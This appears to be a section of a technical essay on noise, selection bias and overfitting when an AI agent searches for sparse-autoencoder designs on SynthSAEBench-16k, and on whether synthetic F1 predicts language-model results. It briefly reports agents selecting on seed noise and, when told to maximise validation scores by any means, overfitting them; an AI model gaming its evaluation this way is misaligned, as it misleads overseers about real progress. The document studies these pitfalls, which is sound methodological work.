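The tests in the previous section assume that someone chose the two methods before seeing their scores. On SynthSAEBench-16k, Claude tried one design after another and kept what scored best. The best of many noisy scores is usually inflated by luck, and an ordinary test doesn't correct for that.

F1 scores on this benchmark vary slightly across training seeds. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list the standard deviations in the benchmark's documentation. At an L0 of 25, they range from 0.0010 for BatchTopK to 0.0044 for Matching Pursuit, with 0.0021 for Matryoshka SAEs, the family that Claude's final design belongs to. The examples below use a standard deviation of 0.002.

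### The best of many equal variants

Suppose a researcher trains 100 variants once each, and none is any better than the baseline. Each score is then the baseline's true average plus a random error. If the errors are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest of $n$ scores exceeds the baseline's average by

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{apparent gain}] = a_n\,\sigma$$

where $a_n$ is the expected value of the largest of $n$ standard normal draws:

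| Variants tried | $a_n$ | Apparent gain in F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.0023 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.0037 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.0050 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.0065 |

With 100 worthless variants, the best looks about 0.005 better. At an F1 of 0.97, that would be a sixth of the remaining errors.

If the researcher retrains the winner with a new seed, the new error is independent of the old one, so the expected lead is zero. This expected drop comes from picking the design for its high first score, not from the design getting worse.

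Real variants do differ a little, so the lead usually shrinks without vanishing. If the variants' true gains are normal around zero with standard deviation $\tau$, the expected true gain of any variant is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2} \times \text{observed gain}$$

With $\tau = 0.001$ and $\sigma = 0.002$, this fraction is a fifth. The highest-scoring of 100 variants looks 0.0056 better but is really 0.0011 better. If the researcher averages each variant's scores over five seeds, the winner looks 0.0034 better, but its true gain rises to 0.0019 because less noise helps the researcher pick a better variant.

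Noise can also make a search reject real improvements. Suppose a lucky run sets a record 0.005 above its variant's true average, and the next variant's true average is 0.003 higher than the first's. The new variant beats the record only if noise raises its score by more than 0.002, which happens 16% of the time.

Seed noise can't explain most of Claude's gain. At 20 minutes per SAE, one GPU can train 144 SAEs in two days. If all 144 variants were equally good, the best would look about 0.005 better by luck, but the actual gain was 0.09. Seed noise could easily explain the measured effect of a component when that effect is very small, as with the TERM loss.

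### The dispute over hill climbing

A commenter on Chanin's post about the search objected that Claude seemed to be optimising directly on the evaluation. He suspected that many claimed gains from automated research are noise, since AI systems can try far more ideas than people can.

The first was a paper he had worked on, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), about probes that detect attempts to misuse Google's Gemini models for cyberattacks. The researchers evaluated about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs found so far. The validation error dropped sharply early on, and the paper attributes this drop to "climbing randomness", because some seeds happened to suit the score being optimised. On separate test data, the chosen programs improved less than the validation curve had suggested. The researchers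 reduced the noise by running several seeds in each evaluation.

The search still closed about half of the gap in test error between the starting design and the best possible probe. The researchers also compared methods by asking which would have the lower test loss if each trained 100 seeds and kept the one with the best validation loss, so that both had the same chance to be lucky. AlphaEvolve's probe beat the ordinary attention probe in more than 96% of bootstrap samples, made by resampling the runs, and was level with the best human-designed probe.

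The commenter's second example came from autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model. The last improvement the agent kept was "random seed 42 -> 137", according to a comment on Hacker News, so in that step the agent was selecting purely on noise. A GitHub discussion quotes Karpathy as saying that seed 137 did not help in another session and that "These things are fragile." A participant there also asked whether so many experiments would spoil the validation set. Some contests now guard against lucky seeds. In one that Prime Intellect describes, for training small language models quickly, a result has to clear a statistical noise floor.

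Chanin largely agreed with the objection. He said that a lot of automated research would be optimizing for noise and that his own study probably contained plenty of this. He still thought such research worthwhile, even if 90% of it were noise, as long as the other 10% produced a real insight.

He is right that searching for ideas is valuable, because a wrong idea does little harm if someone tests it again before relying on it. But this argument doesn't support the reported scores. A reader can't tell from the final F1 which of the five changes belong to the useful tenth.

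### Two kinds of overfitting

The commenter's examples concern luck with seeds. Chanin also suspected that Claude had tuned its design too closely to the one synthetic model, a problem that needs a different remedy.

Retraining the best variants on fresh seeds helps show whether they won by luck. Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, built this check into an agent that develops spacecraft controllers. Their system first measures how much the baseline's results vary across seeds. After the search, it retrains the top few designs on seeds that the search never used and reports the new average instead of the best run. It accepts a design only if that average beats the baseline by at least two standard deviations. It then reverts the agent's edits one at a time to see which ones matter. In one task, five of nine edits mattered individually. Reverting any one of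 the other four seemed to make no difference, but removing all four together made the result worse, so the system kept them.

When a researcher tests several variants, the significance threshold also has to become stricter. A hundred worthless variants, each tested at the 5% level, produce five false positives on average. Holm's method keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here are five invented p-values:

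| Variant | p-value | Holm's threshold | Significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.003 | 0.010 | Yes |
| B | 0.011 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| C | 0.020 | 0.0167 | No |
| D | 0.040 | 0.025 | No |
| E | 0.300 | 0.050 | No |

Without the correction, four variants would have passed the significance test. The comparisons are related because they all share a baseline, but the correction remains valid for related comparisons.

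With 100 variants, the first threshold in Holm's method is 0.0005. A permutation test on five runs against five can't give a p-value below 0.008, so no variant could pass. Eight runs per method would make passing possible, but would require more than 800 training runs. It takes far fewer runs to screen the variants with one run each, choose the best three, and train those three and the baseline on five new seeds. If the test uses only the 20 new runs, Holm's method has to correct for three comparisons instead of 100, and the first threshold rises to 0.0167. This also works for agents, which choose each variant after seeing earlier results and so never have a fixed list of comparisons to correct for during the search.

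Neither remedy detects overfitting to the synthetic model, because every new SAE trains on data with the same properties. For example, if it helps that the design's first group has 128 latents and the data has 128 trees, it will help with every training seed. Similarly, a leave-one-out threshold that works for this benchmark's strong firings might remove many real firings if typical strengths were below 1.

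A good test has to change the generator's overall properties as well as its seed. A new seed gives new feature directions but leaves those properties the same, and a recipe with a dozen settings can hardly encode 16,384 particular directions. It can much more easily be fitted to the number of trees, the firing rates or the typical strengths.

### Do research agents overfit in practice?

The best evidence so far is mixed. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let Claude agents improve models on eight datasets while seeing only validation scores. To test whether the gains were real, they had another model compress each strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh agent then rebuilt the model from that prompt and the training data. The rebuilt models largely matched the performance of the originals, so little of the gain depended on quirks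 of the validation set.

The result changed when the researchers gave agents the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. This gap disappeared when a new agent rebuilt the model from a short prompt.

Claude's SAE would probably pass such a test, since its five changes can be described in a few lines. But the validation and held-out examples in that study came from the same source, so the test shows whether a method works on new samples, which SynthSAEBench-16k already supplies without limit, and not whether it works on data with different properties.

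The paper's mathematics makes the same limit visible. When an agent learns only whether each attempt beat the previous best, the gap between its validation accuracy and its true accuracy is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of validation examples and $N$ counts the possible histories of feedback. With 5,000 examples and seven improvements in 50 attempts, the bound is 4.7 percentage points. If the question is about new synthetic models, each model counts as one example, and the benchmark has only one. Even with $N = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is then 1.36, which says nothing about a score that can't exceed 1.

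The search itself also introduces chance. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that two runs of the same agent can end with meaningfully different scores, even with identical seeds and hardware, because the agent edits the code and orders its experiments differently. The scores of 0.97 and 0.989 came from two separate searches. Comparing them can show that one finished design is better, but not that one way of running the agents is better.

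### A held-out protocol

A commenter under Chanin's post suggested generating variants of the benchmark with other correlations and firing rates and checking whether the best settings carry over. Chanin said he planned to build such a suite. The benchmark's software already allows it. A full test would go as follows:

1. Generate several development models with different feature directions, firing rates, correlations, trees and firing strengths. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right values for a language model, so the models should cover a wide range.
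2. Choose the settings for the test models too, and keep them from both the researcher doing the tuning and the agent.
3. Search on the development models only, and log every trial.
4. Give the baseline the same budget of training runs and the same help from an agent. Otherwise the comparison may only show that one method received more tuning.
5. Freeze every hyperparameter, including the leave-one-out threshold. A setting that has to vary with the data, such as L0, needs a fixed rule that doesn't use the true features.
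6. Train both methods on the test models with new training seeds, and score them once.
7. Report all the trials, including failures and designs that never reached the test.

If someone changes the method after seeing the test scores, those test models become development models, and the next test needs new models.

Random test models may still resemble the development models too closely. A stricter test sorts the models into types, for example crowded, strongly correlated, deeply hierarchical, widely varying in strength, and flat with no trees. The researcher tunes on four types, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each type has been left out once. The search has to start from scratch each round, and the agent must not see notes from earlier rounds, because those rounds included tuning on the type now being tested. If each search takes two days, five rounds take ten days for the new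 method and another ten for the baseline.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have released a suite of this kind. The benchmark's documentation lists only the 16k model. The closest work is *HiPACE* (2026), which varied the sibling correlation, hierarchy size and sparsity of synthetic data to test a theory of when absorption occurs, so it doesn't show whether a tuned design keeps its lead. The original benchmark experiments also varied the data, and Matryoshka SAEs usually stayed ahead, but they were run before Claude's design existed.

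### Synthetic models as a source of variation

With several test models, the size of a method's gain will differ from one to the next. Let $\tau_m$ be the standard deviation of the true gain between models and $\sigma$ the seed noise of one run. If both methods train with $S$ seeds on each of $M$ models, the average gain has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau_m^2}{M} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{MS}}$$

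More seeds shrink only the second term. With $\tau_m = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.002$, five models with five seeds each give a standard error of 0.0045, and using 50 seeds per model barely changes it. Twenty models with one seed each give 0.0023 and take less compute than the five models with five seeds.

The test should therefore treat each model's average gain as one observation. Here are invented gains on six test models, each averaged over five seeds per method:

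| Test model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gain in F1 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.015 | −0.004 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

The average is 0.006 and the standard deviation is 0.0072, so

$$t = \frac{0.006}{0.0072/\sqrt{6}} \approx 2.0$$

With five degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.10. Treating the 30 pairs of runs as independent would give a $t$ of about 4.6 and a p-value below 0.001, but it would be the same mistake as treating 4,096 latents as independent observations.

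The gain on each model matters as much as the average. The method in the table does worse on the fourth model, and with five seeds per method that drop is about three times its standard error. If the fourth model is the only one with strong correlations, the researcher has learned that the method does worse when correlations are strong, which an average over six models would have hidden.

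## Does a higher synthetic F1 mean a better SAE on a language model?

A method that keeps its lead on new synthetic models may not keep it on a language model. Researchers care about synthetic F1 because they hope it predicts which SAE will find more of a language model's features. The evidence that it does is fairly good for large F1 differences between architectures, but there is almost none for differences of 0.01.

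### What a poor score rules out

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test. They reason that the data is built to satisfy the SAE's assumption that features are directions, so an SAE that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model.

The argument assumes that a method that works on language models will also work on this synthetic data. If so, a method that fails on the synthetic data won't work on language models. A method that succeeds on it may still fail on language models, because they may present problems that the synthetic data doesn't contain.

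The premise is plausible only for methods that make the same assumption about features. For example, an SAE might use the preceding words to decide which latents fire. The benchmark draws every sample independently, so this SAE could not benefit from that mechanism and might score worse because of it. A poor score can also come from poor settings, as the two groups' very different results for BatchTopK suggest.

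The argument is also of little use for most of the comparisons people want to make. An SAE with an F1 of 0.97 hasn't failed in any useful sense, so a lower-bound test gives no reason to prefer one with an F1 of 0.98.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also note that SAEs score imperfectly even when features are linear by construction. They conclude that the bottleneck is SAE architectures and their training, not the linear representation hypothesis. The results do show that architecture and training are a bottleneck. But an experiment on linear features can't test whether the hypothesis holds in language models, so its failure there could be a second bottleneck.

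### Five familiar patterns

The benchmark's authors also make a positive case. They list five patterns that earlier work had found in SAEs trained on language models and that their synthetic data reproduce:

- Matryoshka SAEs do well on measures of latent quality despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do badly on those measures.
- SAE latents detect concepts less accurately than supervised probes.
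- Raising L0 increases recall and lowers precision.
- JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs perform about equally well.

They conclude that performance on the benchmark transfers to language models. The five patterns don't all support this equally. Almost any detector gains recall and loses precision when it fires more often, and a classifier trained with labels usually beats one trained without them, so both patterns would probably appear even on very unrealistic data. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs both end up comparing a weighted sum with a threshold, so their similar scores aren't surprising either.

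The first two patterns are better evidence. If the benchmark ranked its five architectures at random, it would put Matryoshka first on F1 and Matching Pursuit first on reconstruction only one time in 25. But the authors put feature trees into the data because they knew SAEs struggle with hierarchy, the problem the Matryoshka design addresses. They also chose the five patterns themselves and don't list any that they looked for and didn't find.

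The remaining evidence gives decent support for the benchmark's broad ranking of architectures. But all five patterns concern large differences or rough equality, so they don't show that an F1 gain of 0.01 or 0.02 within one family of designs carries over to language models.

### What the synthetic data leave out

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge the limits of their synthetic data. Each omission could change which method performs best, though the evidence that it does is much stronger for some omissions than for others.

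Some features may be curved or need more than one dimension. The benchmark paper cites *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) for this possibility. For example, a model might represent the days of the week as points on a circle. No single direction would match that feature, so an SAE would have to cover the circle with several latents that point at different angles.

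This could hurt leave-one-out refinement in particular. Suppose five neighbouring latents together represent one point on the circle at a total strength of 4.5, or about 0.9 each. If the reconstruction is perfect, each latent's leave-one-out score equals its own value, 0.9. A threshold of 1 would remove all five and lose the feature, even though the same threshold works well when a single latent represents each feature at a strength of 4 or 5. This example is only a calculation. The benchmark has no curved features, and its authors say that evaluating SAEs on such data would be difficult.

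The benchmark also simplifies correlation and hierarchy. Every child feature has one parent, and siblings never fire together. In text, "French novelist" belongs under both "French person" and "novelist", and one sentence can mention a poodle and a golden retriever. There is some evidence that such differences can change the rankings, since Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage on networks trained to play board games. They stayed ahead when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations or deepened the trees, but all those experiments kept some form of tree.

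The feature directions are random, whereas a language model may place related concepts close together. That matters because random overlaps partly cancel. In the benchmark, this keeps the interference on any one feature to just under 1. If the 33 other active features, each firing at about 4.5, all overlapped with it in the same direction by the typical 0.036, the interference would be

$$33 \times 4.5 \times 0.036 \approx 5.3$$

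which is more than the strength of a typical real firing. An encoder could subtract the constant part of this with its offset, but not the part that changes with the number of active features. Gerasimov and colleagues' work on GPT-2 suggests that some real features do share low-dimensional subspaces. They studied whether features reappear across seeds, so their results don't tell us which architecture would cope best.

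Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how often they fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the features in their data overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. That supports their choice of overlap, but the ratio of latents to features would be very different. An SAE with 65,000 latents would have one latent for every 15,000 of the billion features, compared with one for every four in the benchmark.

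The benefit of subtracting a reconstruction depends on how many of the active features the SAE covers. If the active features have similar strengths and the SAE correctly subtracts a share $c$ of them, the remaining interference is $\sqrt{1-c}$ times the original. In the benchmark, the 4,096 most frequent features account for about 25 of 34 firings, so a perfect SAE could cut interference roughly in half. If its latents covered only a quarter of the firings, the reduction would be 13%, and a method like leave-one-out refinement could lose most of its advantage over an ordinary encoder.

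Lowering the firing rates did not change the ranking of architectures. But each SAE's L0 was also lowered to match, which is impossible on a language model because the right L0 is unknown. A very wide spread of firing strengths did reverse a ranking, giving the standard L1 SAE the best MCC. If firing strengths in language models vary that much, the benchmark's standard settings favour the wrong design, at least as measured by MCC.

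Finally, the synthetic data may lack phenomena that nobody has thought to include. Activation outliers, which are unusually large values in a model's activations, show how an omission could matter. One of the toy-data papers from the opening section connects them with dead latents. On the synthetic data, Matching Pursuit SAEs had no dead latents at any setting, while Matryoshka SAEs had many at low L0. Anything in real activations that kills latents could therefore harm one architecture much more than another.

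### First attempts on language models

Early trials on language models of the AI agent's changes have been inconclusive. The LISTA encoder, which adds 0.3 times a correction to each latent's first value, seemed to break. With a multiplier smaller than 0.3, any effect was hard to tell from noise. Sorting the Matryoshka latents by firing frequency looked like a probable improvement, but proving it would take many more training runs.

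No cause has been established for the LISTA failure. One possibility is that the active latents overlap more on language models. Suppose $k$ latents are active, every pair has similarity $c$, and the encoder uses the decoder's directions. If the same latents stay active, a correction with weight $\eta$ multiplies the part of the error along their shared direction by

$$1 - \eta\,\big(1 + (k-1)\,c\big)$$

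When the latents don't overlap, a weight of 0.3 gives a factor of 0.7, so the correction shrinks the error. With $k = 100$ active latents and a similarity of $c = 0.1$, the same weight gives a factor of −2.27, so the correction overshoots and leaves an error more than twice as large in the opposite direction. At these values, any weight above about 0.18 would make the error grow. I made up these values of $k$ and $c$, but anyone with a trained SAE could easily measure the real ones before another training run.

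The trials used SAEBench, whose measures gave conflicting results. For example, a change might raise the score for targeted probe perturbation but lower the score for spurious correlation removal. We can learn little from this conflict, because Chanin later concluded that neither measure is fit for evaluating SAEs.

Testing a single change properly on a language model can cost more than $1,000. Comparing two designs at three L0 settings with five seeds each requires 30 SAEs. In Chanin's audit, training one SAE on 1.5 billion tokens took about 12 hours on an H100. The main tests would add around two hours per SAE, for a total of 420 GPU hours, or $1,260 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. Training the same number of SAEs on SynthSAEBench-16k would cost about $30.

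Leave-one-out refinement should take much less compute to test because it needs no retraining. When its F1 of 0.989 was first reported, it had been tested only on synthetic data, not on SAEBench, and there was no indication of how to choose the threshold when the true features are unknown.

### Do language-model tests track feature recovery?

Even a well-funded trial needs a test that gives higher scores to SAEs with better features. Chanin checked whether three SAEBench tests do this by building synthetic versions of them. He ran these on his 35 SAEs for SynthSAEBench-16k (five architectures at seven L0 settings), for which he could also calculate F1 and MCC.

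For sparse probing he made 92 tasks. Some tested whether one feature was firing, and others tested for combinations, such as "feature A and feature B". Targeted probe perturbation used 60 groups of four siblings, and spurious correlation removal used up to 12 pairs of features from different trees. As a control, some tasks used only features outside the 4,096 most frequent. He assumed the SAEs had no latents for these features, so an SAE shouldn't get credit for these tasks if the test is good.

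The table gives rank correlations between the test scores and the two measures of recovery. A value of 1 means the SAEs rank in the same order on both, and −1 means the reverse order. "Covered" features are the 4,096 most frequent.

| Test | Latents used or switched off | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing, single covered features | 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
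| Sparse probing, single covered features | 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, covered and uncovered combined | 16 | +0.82 | +0.46 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, covered | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, covered | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, uncovered | 10 | +0.42 | −0.03 |
| Spurious correlation removal, covered | 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| Spurious correlation removal, covered | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

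Sparse probing was the most reliable kind of test, but it tracked MCC much more closely than F1. Chanin explains that the probe learns its own cutoff for each latent, so unlike F1, it doesn't penalise a latent for firing too often. Leave-one-out refinement raises F1 by removing false firings, and because sparse probing partly ignores these, it is harder to use it to confirm the gain.

Sparse probing accuracy is also close to its maximum. With 16 latents and single covered features, nearly every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A test that can barely separate SAEs that differ this much is unlikely to detect a change of 0.01.

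Targeted probe perturbation, at its standard setting of 10 latents, had no correlation with MCC and a strong negative correlation with F1. It tracked MCC better on features that the SAEs weren't supposed to represent. Switching off 500 latents improved the correlation with MCC, but when Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the score at that setting fell during training for all four.

Spurious correlation removal looks better at its standard setting of 10 latents, but it scored 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above the perfect oracle. One likely reason is that the test always switches off the same number of latents. The oracle stores an unwanted feature in one latent, so switching off nine more can only remove information that the classifier might need. An SAE that spreads the feature over ten latents loses less of that information when all ten are switched off. The same problem would explain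 why better SAEs scored worse when the test switched off 500.

These correlations reflect differences between the SAEs in both architecture and L0. For most architectures, a higher L0 lowers F1 while MCC rises or levels off. A test whose scores merely rose with L0 would therefore tend to correlate positively with MCC and negatively with F1. Researchers usually want to compare architectures at the same L0, but this experiment has only five SAEs at each L0 setting, too few to check the correlations within a single setting.

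Chanin repeated the experiment on three altered synthetic models. The correlation between spurious correlation removal and MCC was +0.90 when firing strengths varied more, +0.30 when features fired half as often, and −0.10 when they fired 50% more often. He considers these differences too large to be noise from the choice of tasks. But each figure comes from only five trained SAEs. A random ordering of five would give a correlation of ±0.9 or stronger 8% of the time, and a true correlation of 0.65 is compatible with all three results. This experiment therefore doesn't establish that the test depends on the data, though it may well do so.

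A more basic mismatch is that F1 depends on an SAE's decoder directions, while three of the SAEBench measures depend only on when latents fire. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B and left its encoder alone. On synthetic data, this should reduce F1 almost to zero. On Gemma, sparse probing changed from 0.858 to 0.857, and sae-probes and automated interpretation didn't change at all. The other three measures, including RAVEL, fell sharply.

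When a synthetic improvement produces no gain on SAEBench, either the improvement didn't transfer or the test couldn't detect it. A gain in one SAEBench measure is also ambiguous, because the measures often disagree. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 across the four quite different SAEs that Chanin trained on Gemma, but only 0.08 across four variants of the Matryoshka design.

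His validity experiment compares synthetic recovery with synthetic tests, so it doesn't show whether synthetic F1 predicts anything on a real model. A direct study could train a dozen designs on both synthetic and language-model data, then correlate their synthetic F1 with their sae-probes scores. With 12 designs, a rank correlation of about 0.59 would be statistically significant. If each design had three seeds and each language-model run took three hours, those runs would take 108 GPU hours. This would cost less than the $1,000 comparison above. It would test whether the benchmark is useful in general, but couldn't confirm any particular small gain.

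### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues raise a stronger doubt about the language-model measures in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained three kinds of baseline SAE on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. One had a frozen random decoder and another had a frozen random encoder. In the third, which they call soft-frozen, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

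They report that these baselines match fully trained SAEs. For BatchTopK on Gemma, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on automated interpretation and the trained SAE scored 0.90. On causal editing, measured with RAVEL, the soft-frozen version scored 0.73 and the trained SAE 0.72. On sparse probing, the best baseline scored 0.69 and the trained SAE 0.72.

Saying that the baselines match trained SAEs overstates the full set of results. Different baselines did best on causal editing and sparse probing. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.66 on sparse probing, while the frozen-decoder version that scored 0.69 on sparse probing scored only 0.55 on causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues also ran 30 significance tests for each measure, and trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for sparse probing and 20 for causal editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so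 the nonsignificant results don't show that the baselines and trained SAEs are equal.

The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. The authors calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within a similarity of 0.8 of any random starting direction. But a decoder direction can stay that close to its starting point and still turn a long way towards a feature. If the two are perpendicular, the direction can reach a similarity to the feature of

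$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$$

By chance alone, the closest of the SAE's 73,728 random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.1. The baseline therefore leaves plenty of room for learning, and its encoder trains freely. The authors' results for tighter limits help to separate the two measures. These are for BatchTopK on Gemma, with sparse probing on a single latent:

| Minimum similarity to the random start | Possible similarity to a feature | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
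| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | About 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Causal editing gets worse as the decoder is constrained more tightly, with most of the drop at the most constrained end. It seems to require decoder directions that are partly learned, but they don't have to be accurate. Sparse probing hardly depends on the decoder, as expected, since the test uses only the encoder.

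Chanin's audit offers a partial counterpoint. His SAE with a random encoder and a random decoder scored well below a published SAE on all six measures he tried. The two findings are compatible because the measures can distinguish a trained SAE from one that has learned nothing, but are much worse at distinguishing a fully trained SAE from a partially trained one, and worse still at distinguishing a very good SAE from a slightly better one.

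Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not of SAEs. But they also infer that TopK's advantage on synthetic data doesn't carry over to language models, because its frozen versions stayed competitive with the fully trained one on Gemma. Their own argument undermines this inference, because if these measures can't show that an SAE has found the true features, a similar score can't show that TopK failed to find them.
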